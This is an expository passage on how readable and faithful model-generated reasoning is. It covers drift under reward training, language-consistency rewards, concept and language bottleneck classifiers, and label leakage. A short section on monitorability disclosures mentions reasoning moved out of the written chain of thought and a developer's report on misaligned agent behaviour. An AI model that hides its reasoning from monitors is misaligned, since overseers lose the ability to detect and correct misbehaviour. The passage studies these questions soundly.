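Their experiments test when drift occurs in practice. They trained three small language models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, either by rewarding right answers or by having the models imitate written solutions, and repeated each kind of training five times. To measure readability, they showed growing portions of the reasoning to three other small models, which had to guess the first model's final answer without seeing the question.

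| Model | Right before training (%) | Right after reward training (%) | Right after imitation (%) | Readability, reward minus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 |

(The figures before training add up right answers in the first and the last place, because the untrained models often went on to invent and answer further questions. A negative value in the last column means that the readers did worse with the reasoning of the reward-trained models.)

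Reward training made the text of Llama and Gemma harder to use, and the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so it didn't need new ways of reasoning. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that the text drifts when the task is new to the model. The results fit this hypothesis, but the evidence for the case without drift comes from Qwen alone. The readers were also models, and a text that states its result early would do well on this test even if it explained little.

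Reward-trained copies of Llama understood each other's reasoning less well than imitation-trained copies did, and the same was true of Gemma. The copies of each model were trained on the same data but from different random starting points. Each reward-trained copy's language had drifted in its own way, so a person or model that had learned to read one copy's reasoning would not necessarily be able to read another's.

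### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

The best-known large-scale case is R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model whose reasoning sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the underlying model, which had learned from text in several languages. Sullivan and Koller are unsure how much of the mixing counts as language drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

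For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

    language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but remained stable with it. The reward left mathematical performance comparable and made performance on a coding benchmark slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable text.

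Rewarding a model for keeping to one language may not reduce its accuracy in every case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on training models to reason in Greek, cites a small-scale result in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a language reward restored it without any loss of accuracy.

Language consistency also covers only a narrow part of readability. The earlier line "3rd, 又 leak, wonderful≠good" scores 0.8, because four of its five words are English if "3rd" counts as one. Replacing 又 with "again" raises the score to 1.0, but the clerk still has to work out what the line means. "Giraffe giraffe" also scores 1.0. The reward can keep a model from switching languages, but it can't make the model write sentences or use words in their ordinary sense.

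### Text that trains models well and text that people can follow

Even in a single language, the text that helps a model most may not be the text that people find clearest. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in a study that they reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) and, more fully, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025). They trained four models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about events that overlap in time. An example is which other employer someone worked for while at a particular university. Each training question came with the right answer and one of four kinds of reasoning:

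- the original chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of it in less than 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of it, also by GPT-4o-mini
- a short text that a program assembled by rule, naming the relation in time and quoting the relevant fact

R1's own chains of thought produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and the rule-based texts did worse than the summaries and explanations. The researchers then recruited 100 people and assigned 25 to each kind of text. Each participant rated five examples from 1 to 5.

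| Kind of text | "I could follow each step" | "Helped me understand why" | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 chain of thought | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Rule-based text | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.42 |

People thus found the text that was most useful for training the hardest to follow. They rated the rule-based text the clearest and the least mentally demanding, though the summaries and explanations took less effort. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the text that trains a model from the text they show users.

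Readability itself may not have made the difference to the models. R1's chains of thought are much longer than the other texts, so a model trained on them may write more before it answers and benefit from the extra steps. The training texts also didn't always have to be correct to help. On the same task, one small model reached 63.9% when trained on rule-based texts with wrong relations and wrong facts, 52.9% with correct ones, and 60.3% with no reasoning. The order changed with a larger model (79.3%, 82.0% and 82.9%), and on another set of questions both small models did better with correct texts than with wrong ones.

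The ratings don't measure faithfulness either, although one of the survey's headings uses the word. Under that heading, participants judged whether the text had gaps and agreed with the facts in the question, which are matters of plausibility. They also agreed quite strongly that the explanations helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, but a different model wrote those explanations after R1 had answered. Separating the two kinds of text, as the researchers recommend, would give people something easier to read, but it wouldn't show whether that text describes what produced the answer.

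### How readable current models are

R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum for legibility in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), and four other reasoning models scored between 97.3% and 99.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the texts from 0 (unintelligible or in another language) to 4 (easy to follow and entirely in the user's language), and none scored below 2.

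These results probably differ from the ratings Bhambri's participants gave R1 because the two studies asked different questions. Emmons and colleagues graded only chains of thought that had led to correct answers on hard problems, and their scale allows detours and great length as long as a person could follow the text. Bhambri's participants had to read the whole text and said how tiring it was. The AI grader in the Emmons study doesn't get tired and may understand text that a person couldn't follow, though it lowered its scores sharply when the researchers deliberately garbled the texts.

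In a larger comparison, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave two small models longer and longer portions of them. They counted a text as more legible if it helped the small models reach the right answer early. Across the 12 models, legibility had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in legibility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which were third and fourth in accuracy, ranked first and third in legibility, so strong models can write text that weaker readers can use. Those two models wrote long, repetitive text, which may help a small model but annoy a person.

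For the leading commercial models, outsiders mostly depend on what the developers disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Monitorability is how well an observer can use the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. It can fall even if the text stays readable, for instance if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible.

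A more direct sign of trouble with readability comes from a report on misaligned behaviour by OpenAI's agents, in which the company printed plain-language interpretations next to the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman infer that it probably did so because readers would have struggled with the original. They recommend that all developers publish average legibility scores on the scale from 0 to 4, using an AI grader calibrated against human ratings. So far only Google reports legibility in this form, and the companies' figures are not comparable.

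### One list, two opposite labels

A list in perfectly ordinary English can still fail to explain a decision, because it leaves out how its items are related. Suppose the shop's generator writes "refund, delay, polite" for both of these messages:

    A.  Could you please refund my order? Because of the delay, it missed
        my daughter's birthday.

B.  Thank you for the refund, which I hadn't even asked for. The delay
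        was only a day, and your staff were so polite about it.

The right label for A is "complaint", and for B it is "praise". The list fits both messages. A sentence for each separates them:

    A.  The customer is politely asking for a refund because a delay
        spoiled a birthday.

    B.  The customer is thanking polite staff for an unrequested refund
        after a short delay.

Unlike the list, the sentences show which label an item supports. The customer wants a refund in A and has already received one in B, so "refund" supports "complaint" in A and "praise" in B. "Polite" describes the customer in A and the staff in B. The sentences also give some idea of an item's weight, since a delay that ruins a birthday matters more than a delay of a day. "Because" in the first sentence shows how two items combine, by marking the delay as the reason for the request.

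A list can also easily lose a negation. If a customer writes "I don't want a refund, I want the kettle I ordered", the list "refund, kettle, order" wrongly suggests that the customer wants a refund. The 2020 generator similarly lost a "not" in its answer about the folding chair.

How the facts combine matters most when a decision follows a rule. Suppose the shop accepts a return only if the item is unopened and arrives within 30 days. The text "unopened, 40 days" gives both relevant facts, but a clerk who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether being unopened is enough. From "The item is unopened but came back ten days too late", the clerk can tell that it isn't.

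If the classifier receives only the list, it must give A and B the same probabilities, because their lists are identical, so it will get at least one of them wrong. If it also receives the messages, it can label both correctly, but the clerk would then see the same explanation beside opposite decisions, because the list leaves out whatever made the difference.

Full sentences can still leave this information out. "The message concerns a refund, a delay and politeness" is grammatical but adds nothing to the list. A list of phrases can preserve a lot of the information. For example, "refund requested, birthday missed, polite customer" is enough to distinguish A from B. Whether the text states the relations on which the decision depends matters more than whether it uses full sentences, though full sentences make those relations easier to state.

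### When a list is enough

For some classifiers a list leaves out nothing that matters. Suppose a classifier assigns each word a fixed number of points towards "complaint" and adds them up:

    refund  +1.0
    delay   +0.8
    polite  −0.5
    total   +1.3

A standard formula turns the total into a probability of 0.79 for "complaint". Word order, negation and the customer's reasons don't affect this calculation, so a sentence that described them would be less faithful than the list. The classifier will also wrongly label message B "complaint". The list and its points explain this mistake exactly, because they show that the word "refund" adds points toward "complaint" no matter who wanted the refund.

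The clerk needs to see the points for each word as well as the words themselves, because the list "refund, delay, polite" doesn't show that "polite" counted against the label the classifier chose. The 2020 similarity classifier could supply these points, and some later systems attach learned weights to a list of concepts.

A list that gives each word a single number is inaccurate when the words affect one another. Suppose the classifier subtracts two more points when "refund" and "thank you" occur together, because grateful customers have usually received their money. The effect of "refund" is then +1.0 in some messages and −1.0 in others, so the explanation has to mention the pair. A large language model can relate any word of its input to any other, so a bare list is unlikely to account for its decisions, even when every item on the list influenced them.

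### Asking for clues before a label

Some prompting methods try to get the benefits of both forms. Clue and reasoning prompting (CARP), introduced in 2023, asks a model for clues in the text and reasoning about them before it gives the label. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) reports, in an overview of earlier work, that CARP's developers tested it with a version of GPT-3 on short opinions, film reviews and news articles, and compared it with plain prompts and ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. None of the other 11 studies in the overview used CARP. Most used plain prompts, and a few used chains of thought.

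The shop could apply the idea to the message about the kettle:

    Clues:      "third kettle", "leaks as well", "Wonderful"
    Reasoning:  The customer calls a repeated fault wonderful, so the praise
                is sarcastic.
    Label:      complaint

The clues alone conflict, since "wonderful" is normally a word of praise. The reasoning step adds that the customer is applying the word to a fault. It also lets the clerk first check that the clues occur in the message, which takes a few seconds, and then consider separately whether they support the conclusion.

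But the reasoning step brings back the problems of free text. The model can't easily invent the clues, which are quotations, but it might choose ones that fit a label it was already likely to give because of the order number. It can also still use the whole message, not only the clues, when it writes the label. A tester could remove "Wonderful" from the list and have the model continue. If the reasoning still mentions sarcasm, the model probably got it from the message rather than the list.

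### What readers do with words and with sentences

Some evidence bears on whether people work better with words or with sentences, although it concerns highlighted parts of an input, not text written by a model. In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues asked online workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some workers saw the plain text. Others saw it with about 10% highlighted, either as single words or as whole sentences. The highlights marked the parts that had contributed most to a classifier's prediction.

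| Highlighting | Film reviews, correct labels (%) | Wikipedia articles, correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 62 |
| Single words | 80 | 61 |
| Sentences | 84 | 65 |

Workers did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks. The difference was not statistically significant on either task, though Zafar and colleagues call it significant. The p-values were 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons. On the reviews, workers did best with no highlighting.

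Their reasons for expecting sentences to work better also apply to generated lists of words. Scattered words lose their context, they are often near-synonyms, and a reader has to jump between them. The 2020 hypothesis "questions confusion confused puzzled confuse" has the first two faults. A generated list is worse than highlighted words in one respect, because it has no surrounding line to read. A worker who wondered what a highlighted "not" referred to could read the rest of the line.

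Lists still have advantages. The clerk can read "refund, delay, polite" at a glance and check each item against the message, while a paragraph of reasoning takes longer to read than the message. An irrelevant item is also easy to spot in a list, whereas a "because" in a fluent sentence can make a weak connection look like a finding. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case was text that is convincing but unfaithful, and a list contains less that could persuade a reader. The raters in 2020 preferred short lists to longer, more natural text, so they did not favor text just because it was fluent.

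A list is risky because readers supply the connections between its words themselves. A clerk who sees "refund, delay, polite" beside the label "complaint" will easily imagine a patient customer who has waited too long for a parcel and wants the money back. That story may be wrong about the message, and the model may have used nothing like it. Because the story is only in the clerk's head, there is also no false sentence on the page for anyone to correct.

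A list with labelled items avoids some of this at little cost in length:

    refund:  requested
    delay:   missed a birthday
    polite:  the customer

This resembles the rule-based texts that Bhambri's participants found clearest, which named a relation and quoted a fact. The clerk can check each line against the message. Message B would have different entries under the same three headings.

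## Models in which the classifier sees only the text

A classifier that sees the customer's message can ignore whatever the generator wrote, whether that is a list or a sentence. The shop can rule this out by giving the classifier only the text. This design is a bottleneck, and it removes the path around the text:

    x → z → y

    p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z)

The last factor no longer contains the message x, so once the text z is fixed, nothing in the message can change the label. The order number, for example, can affect the label only through the text. The 2020 similarity classifier, which never saw the question, was an early bottleneck model.

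The guarantee is only that any influence of the message on the label passes through the text. A classifier that always answered "complaint" would also meet it. But if different messages get different labels, and the classifier doesn't choose at random, the labels differ because the texts differ, so the clerk doesn't need to remove the text to find out whether it matters.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the classifier uses the text. Suppose the generator happens to end sentences about complaints with a full stop, but not others. The classifier could learn to rely only on the full stop. The clerk would read "The customer has received another faulty kettle and is being sarcastic." and attribute the label to the fault and the sarcasm, when it depended on the punctuation. Training the two models separately makes them unlikely to develop a shared code, but the classifier can still learn to rely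 on accidental patterns in the generator's text.

The bottleneck also does not show why the generator wrote the text, and the order number may still have been the cause. The unexplained part of the decision is now in the generator instead of the classifier.

A system may be called a bottleneck model even though its classifier sees more than the text. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida) describes a system that writes an explanation of an image and then bases its prediction on the explanation. But its classifier also receives features of the image, as *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the prediction can use information that isn't in the explanation.

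### Scoring concepts and adding them up

One way to build a bottleneck is to replace free text with answers to a fixed set of questions. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) does this with Text Bottleneck Models, in which each question concerns a concept, such as the variety of a restaurant's menu.

The system starts with no concepts and finds them from its mistakes. Suppose it already scores restaurant reviews for food and atmosphere. It can't distinguish a three-star review that praises both but complains of limited choice from a five-star review that praises everything, because both get the same scores. It shows such reviews to GPT-4, which proposes a new concept, in this case "menu variety". The system keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of the training data. After 30 rounds, it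 has at most 30 concepts.

To classify a new text, GPT-4 answers the question for each concept and quotes the passage that supports its answer. The system turns the answers into scores of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the text is unclear or doesn't mention the concept. A linear layer multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results.

The shop's version might have three concepts. For the message about the third leaking kettle, with invented weights towards "complaint", the calculation could be:

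| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product works | −1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| The problem has happened before | +1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| The customer's verdict is favourable | +1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | +1.1 |

The usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), gives "complaint" a probability of 0.75. The clerk can see an error in the last row, where GPT-4 took "Wonderful" literally. Correcting that score to −1 changes its contribution to +1.2, the total to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97. The weights are the same for every message, so they also describe the classifier's general policy.

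This arithmetic is exact, but each score comes from a large model whose computation is not explained. Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of crowd workers. The scores agreed 82% of the time on restaurant reviews, averaged over the concepts, but only 57% of the time on fake news, partly because GPT-4 would rate a text as fact-checkable although it had no outside sources to check against.

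The accuracy also depended on the task. On three sentiment datasets the system averaged 89.6%, close to the 90.0% of a GPT-3.5 model with ordinary fine-tuning, though both had only about 250 training examples per dataset. On six other datasets it averaged 74.5%, against 82.3% for GPT-3.5. The largest gap was on fake news, at 75.5% against 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into independent judgements that can be added up, whereas the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it. Their system is also expensive to run, since the number of GPT-4 calls per text grows with the number of concepts.

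### Building the concepts into the network

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid those calls by training a network to produce the concept scores itself. They build the classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A small model that turns sentences into vectors scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
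3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's true one.
4. A language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores in a layer with one neuron for each concept.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the label from those neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.

A concept's contribution is again its weight multiplied by its score, although the scores are now continuous. With RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the underlying network, the results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning:

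| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Concepts, no correction (%) | Concepts, with correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| News topics | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The extra computing time was also small. Scoring 560,000 encyclopedia texts against 476 concepts took 1.7 hours, and training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would have required more than 266 million calls.

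However, the correction makes the scores harder to interpret. The customer who thanked the shop's staff for a refund after a short delay is an example. If "delay" is on the list of complaint concepts, the correction sets its score to zero for this message, because the true label is "praise". The network therefore learns to give high "delay" scores mainly to messages that it already identifies as complaints. The score then reflects the network's prediction of the label as well as the delay, and the clerk can't separate the two. This may partly explain why the correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 points on average.

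The concept names are for human readers, and the linear layer receives only numbers. Sun and colleagues tested one name by removing the "overpriced" neuron from the Yelp classifier. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced. The name therefore describes the neuron fairly well, but about a fifth of the affected reviews may have activated it for another reason. Online workers also rated how well the names fitted the texts that activated each neuron most, averaging 4.12 out of 5. These ratings are less informative about weaker activations, which can also add up.

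Continuous scores can hold more of this hidden information than yes-or-no scores. For example, the last digits of a 0.8137 score for "delay" can carry information unrelated to delays. According to Cagliyan and colleagues, earlier work found that rounding scores to yes or no makes this kind of leakage much harder but significantly lowers accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A few hundred concepts don't provide enough information to choose the next word, so they added unnamed neurons beside the named ones. These neurons again let information bypass the concepts. To counter this, they trained the unnamed neurons to contain no information from which a classifier could identify the concept. On the encyclopedia topics, increasing the activation of one concept's neuron then produced text on the intended topic 76% of the time,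 compared with 21% without this training.

Later work varies where the concepts sit in the network and what form they take. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept bottlenecks at several layers, whereas many earlier systems have only one, near the output. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on recognizing hate speech, uses single adjectives as concepts, partly because language models can judge well whether an adjective fits a text.

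### A summary that a second model reads

A fixed list of concepts can only describe what someone, or some model, thought to include. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, use free text instead, to describe what a student knows. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's past questions and answers and writes a summary. Another, the decoder, reads the summary and a new question and predicts whether the student will answer it correctly. With H for the history, S for the summary and q for the new question:

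    S = encoder(H)
    p(correct | q, S) = decoder(q, S)

The decoder receives the new question but not the history. The same summary has to work for every question, so the encoder can't tailor it to one of them.

The encoder can learn from a reward based on how well the decoder reconstructs past answers from the summary, how well it predicts new ones, how long the summary is, and whether the summary has a required structure. For each student, the encoder writes several summaries, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The decoder stays fixed during this training.

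In their main training experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar trained a 12-billion-parameter encoder on 800 simulated students and rewarded it only for the decoder's accuracy on 20 new questions. Each student had mastered some skills but not others and had some systematic misconceptions. For students with three or more misconceptions, accuracy rose from 74% to 82%. The summaries described the students' skills better, but the rate at which they identified misconceptions did not change significantly. Training can therefore make a summary more useful to the decoder without making it better at identifying misconceptions, which may be what a teacher cares about most.

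When the structure term rewarded summaries for including the word "misconception", the share that used it rose from under 80% to over 95%. The reward can therefore control what a summary mentions, but a summary receives it whether or not the misconception is real.

Because the students were simulated, the researchers also knew the true description of each one. GPT-4o predicted the answers with 98% accuracy from these descriptions and about 80% from summaries it had written itself. Reading a good summary was therefore easy, and most of the errors came from writing it. Pairing strong and weak models supported this conclusion. Accuracy was 71.5% with GPT-4o as encoder and a 3-billion-parameter model as decoder, and 64.9% with the roles reversed.

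One simulated student had mastered everything except division, but failed on any problem involving a 6 or negative numbers and forgot to carry in addition. The summary from a trained encoder correctly reported the failure at division. It mentioned trouble with negative results, but only as part of a weakness in subtraction. It also reported trouble with multiplying by "6 or 7" and missed the carrying error. A teacher could use much of this summary, but it is not a precise diagnosis.

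### Did the summary cost accuracy?

Berthon and van der Schaar compared the bottleneck with direct prompting, in which the same model sees the full history. They made the comparison on the simulated students and on real students from Eedi, a mathematics platform.

| Model | Simulated, direct (%) | Simulated, summary (%) | Eedi, direct (%) | Eedi, summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 63 | 79 | 58 | 62 |
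| GPT-4o | 85 | 80 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 87 | 71 | 68 |

Gemma did better with the summary than with the full history, but its AUC, another measure in the same study, was lower. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the student got right than to one that the student got wrong. For Gemma on the simulated students, it was 0.96 with the full history and 0.85 with the summary. With the full history, Gemma ranked the questions very well but probably chose one of the two answers too often when it had to decide. The summary reduced that bias but also lost information. AUC was lower with the summary for all four open models in this test.

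The researchers also ran 14 established methods for modelling students. The best of these reached 90% accuracy on the simulated students and 72% on Eedi. A bottleneck with GPT-5 as encoder and a specially trained decoder reached 70% on Eedi, only slightly better than always predicting "correct", which would score about 68%. The bottleneck's AUC of 0.73 is better evidence that it predicts well, since none of the 14 methods exceeded 0.67. The established methods need data from many students, while a bottleneck with GPT-5 as both encoder and decoder works without any training.

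The strongest argument for the design may be that a teacher can edit the summary. Berthon and van der Schaar removed all the questions about one skill from each simulated student's history, then added one sentence to the summary, saying, for example, that the student had mastered addition apart from any misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%. Because the decoder doesn't receive the student's history, a teacher's correction is likely to take effect, but a mistaken sentence would presumably take effect just as easily.

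### What gets lost in words

The loss is easier to see with images, because much of a picture is hard to describe. Cagliyan and colleagues had a vision model write several captions (usually five) for each image, without training it for the task. A program then replaced any class names in the captions with a phrase such as "the object". A separate text classifier learned to name the class from the censored captions alone. The table compares this method with HybridCBM, a recent concept model whose classifier works from image features.

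| Images | Captions only (%) | HybridCBM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday classes (CIFAR-10) | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| 100 everyday classes (CIFAR-100) | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Bird species | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| Food | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Flowers | 84.2 | 99.2 |
| 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 73.9 | 83.7 |

The systems use different underlying networks, so the differences don't isolate the effect of using text. The pattern still makes sense, because a caption can easily distinguish a ship from a frog but may not mention what distinguishes two similar flowers.

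Editing the captions changed the predictions, as it should in a bottleneck model. Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three datasets and added to each caption the phrase that counted most towards the correct class. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. But they used the correct label to choose the phrase and did not check that the image showed the feature it described. The result shows that the classifier responds to the words, but not that the original captions omitted something visible.

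The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the model that generates the text. *Reading Is Believing* (Udo and Koshinaka, 2024) classified photographs by type of disaster from captions alone. Captions from an old model gave 42% accuracy, and those from two newer models gave 71% and 78%. Text from CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes prompts for image generators, gave the highest accuracy, 85%, slightly above the 84% of the best image classifier. For a photograph of a hurricane, the tool produced an ordinary caption followed by "stormy seas, stormy sea, rough seas, tumultuous sea" and similar phrases. It also often added irrelevant phrases, such as "movie poster". The most accurate bottleneck therefore used a repetitive list that nobody had intended for human readers, much like the hypotheses of 2020.

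### Why pipelines did badly on reasoning

In 2020 it seemed that bottlenecks might be a poor choice for questions that need reasoning. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a strict pipeline with a joint model. In the pipeline, one model wrote an explanation and another used the explanation to choose among the candidate answers. The joint model wrote the answer and then an explanation. All the models were 220-million-parameter versions of T5, a language model from 2019.

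| Task | End-to-end (%) | Joint (%) | Pipeline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| Everyday knowledge, three choices | 69.2 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| Everyday knowledge, five choices | 61.8 | 55.6 | 45.5 |

The joint model was more accurate than the pipeline, by 10 or 11 points on everyday knowledge. But it wrote its explanation only after its answer, whereas the pipeline's answer depended on the text.

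Weak explanations were only part of the problem. Even with human-written explanations, a classifier that saw only the explanation and the choices got 84.8% of the three-choice questions right, compared with 90.4% when it also saw the question. With five choices, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. People normally write explanations for readers who can see the question, but a bottleneck hides the question from the classifier. For example, the CoS-E explanation that a hamburger with friends usually "indicates a good time" makes sense to someone who knows the question, but a classifier that sees only this and the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" has to guess what the question is.

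Stronger models have changed some of this. GPT-5 predicted simulated students' answers equally well with and without a bottleneck, and GPT-4o's performance barely dropped when it read a true description. Better captioning models doubled the accuracy of Udo and Koshinaka's classifier. These tasks differ from the 2020 questions, so the results don't prove that a modern pipeline would match a joint model on those questions. But they suggest that much of the old gap came from small models writing poor text rather than from the bottleneck itself. The designer can also avoid the hamburger problem by letting the classifier see the question and withholding only the evidence, as Berthon and van der Schaar do.

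But a generator strong enough to write everything the classifier needs can also work out the answer and write it down.

### Text that gives away the label

Suppose the shop's generator reads the message about the kettle and writes "This is clearly a complaint." The classifier reads that sentence and outputs "complaint". The label depends entirely on the generated text, as the bottleneck requires, and accuracy may be high, but the clerk learns nothing about why the message was labelled a complaint. This is called label leakage. A bottleneck makes it more likely because no text is easier to classify than the label itself.

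Leakage also occurs with concepts. In a manual check of six datasets, Ludan and colleagues found that 15% of their concepts restated the task instead of breaking it down. A complaint classifier with the concept "the customer is complaining" would have this fault.

Many measures of explanation quality make this problem worse. A common approach is to measure how much an explanation helps an observer, called a simulator, predict the model's output. By that standard, the label alone is a perfect explanation. Chan and colleagues use this to test such measures. Nothing agrees with the label better than the label itself, so a sound measure of agreement should give it the highest score.

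Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained a T5 model as the simulator and had it predict the output of the model under study in three conditions: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the simulator succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The method then calculates how much the explanation adds to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gives the two groups equal weight:

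    gain = (share right with input and explanation) − (share right with input alone)

    LAS = ½ · (gain for leaking) + ½ · (gain for non-leaking)

For 100 of the shop's messages, the invented results might be:

| Explanations | Messages | Right with message alone | Right with both | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 |

Over all the messages, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 18 points, from 72% to 90%. The adjusted score is only 7.5, because the explanations that didn't give away the label were misleading.

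"This is clearly a complaint" would fall in the leaking group. "It is their third one" would probably not, because it could describe a loyal customer, although it helps a reader who also has the message. "The kettle leaks, like the two before it" would also fall in the leaking group, even though it is a good reason. The method therefore can't distinguish a bare label from a good reason that makes the label obvious. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, and they estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

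On CoS-E, human explanations scored 14.7. A system that wrote its explanation before choosing an answer, like that of Rajani and colleagues, scored 3.8. One that wrote an explanation for every candidate answer before choosing scored 10.3. Hase and colleagues also acted as simulators themselves for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the T5 model's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed less (0.29).

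Online workers also rated explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and the adjusted score had little connection with the ratings. People who judge explanations by how convincing they are may therefore reward leakage without noticing it.

The adjusted score is of little use for a strict bottleneck. The classifier predicts the label from the text alone, so a good simulator can usually do so too, and nearly every text will count as leaking. Other precautions are needed. Censoring the label, as Cagliyan and colleagues do with class names, removes "This is clearly a complaint" but lets through "The customer is very unhappy with us".

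A more effective approach is to withhold the classifier's task from the generator. The 2020 generator was never given the candidate answers, and Berthon and van der Schaar's encoder isn't given the questions the student will face next. The shop could do something similar by using one text for several decisions, such as whether a message is a complaint, whether it needs a reply today and which department should handle it. To serve all three, the text would have to mention the leaking kettle, because "This is clearly a complaint" would help with only the first.

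## Testing whether the answer depends on the text

Most language models in use have no bottleneck. A model that writes a chain of thought can still use the original message when it chooses a label, so the shop has to test whether the label depends on the text. The shop might test whether the model needs the text, by checking if it gets more labels right when it writes first. It might also test whether the text influences a particular label, by checking if a different text would have led to a different label.

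Suppose the model labels the message about the third leaking kettle "complaint" even when it writes nothing first, but answers "praise" when a tester replaces the model's text with "The customer is delighted with the new kettle". The model doesn't need the text for this message, but the text still influences the label. If this is true of all the shop's messages, accuracy is the same with and without the text, yet a misleading sentence could change any of the labels.

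### How much it helps to write first

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared seven ways of getting a model to classify a text. They tested four small and five large models (their abstract says ten in all) on news topics, types of question, film reviews, ironic tweets and sarcastic tweets. The seven strategies were:

- a direct answer
- a chain of thought
- several chains of thought, with a vote on the label
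- a tree of partial chains, in which the model follows the most promising branch
- a graph, in which separate lines of reasoning can merge
- "bagging of cues", in which the model writes several separate fragments, each with its own tentative label, and a vote or score combines the labels
- a long chain of thought, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) instead of 512

Guo and colleagues conclude that chains of thought, with or without voting, typically improve results by 1% to 3% on large models. Their detailed scores suggest a smaller gain for a single chain of thought. It scored about half a point higher than a direct answer on average, and did worse in 10 of the 25 combinations of large model and dataset. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Methods such as voting and tree search used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as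 a direct answer.

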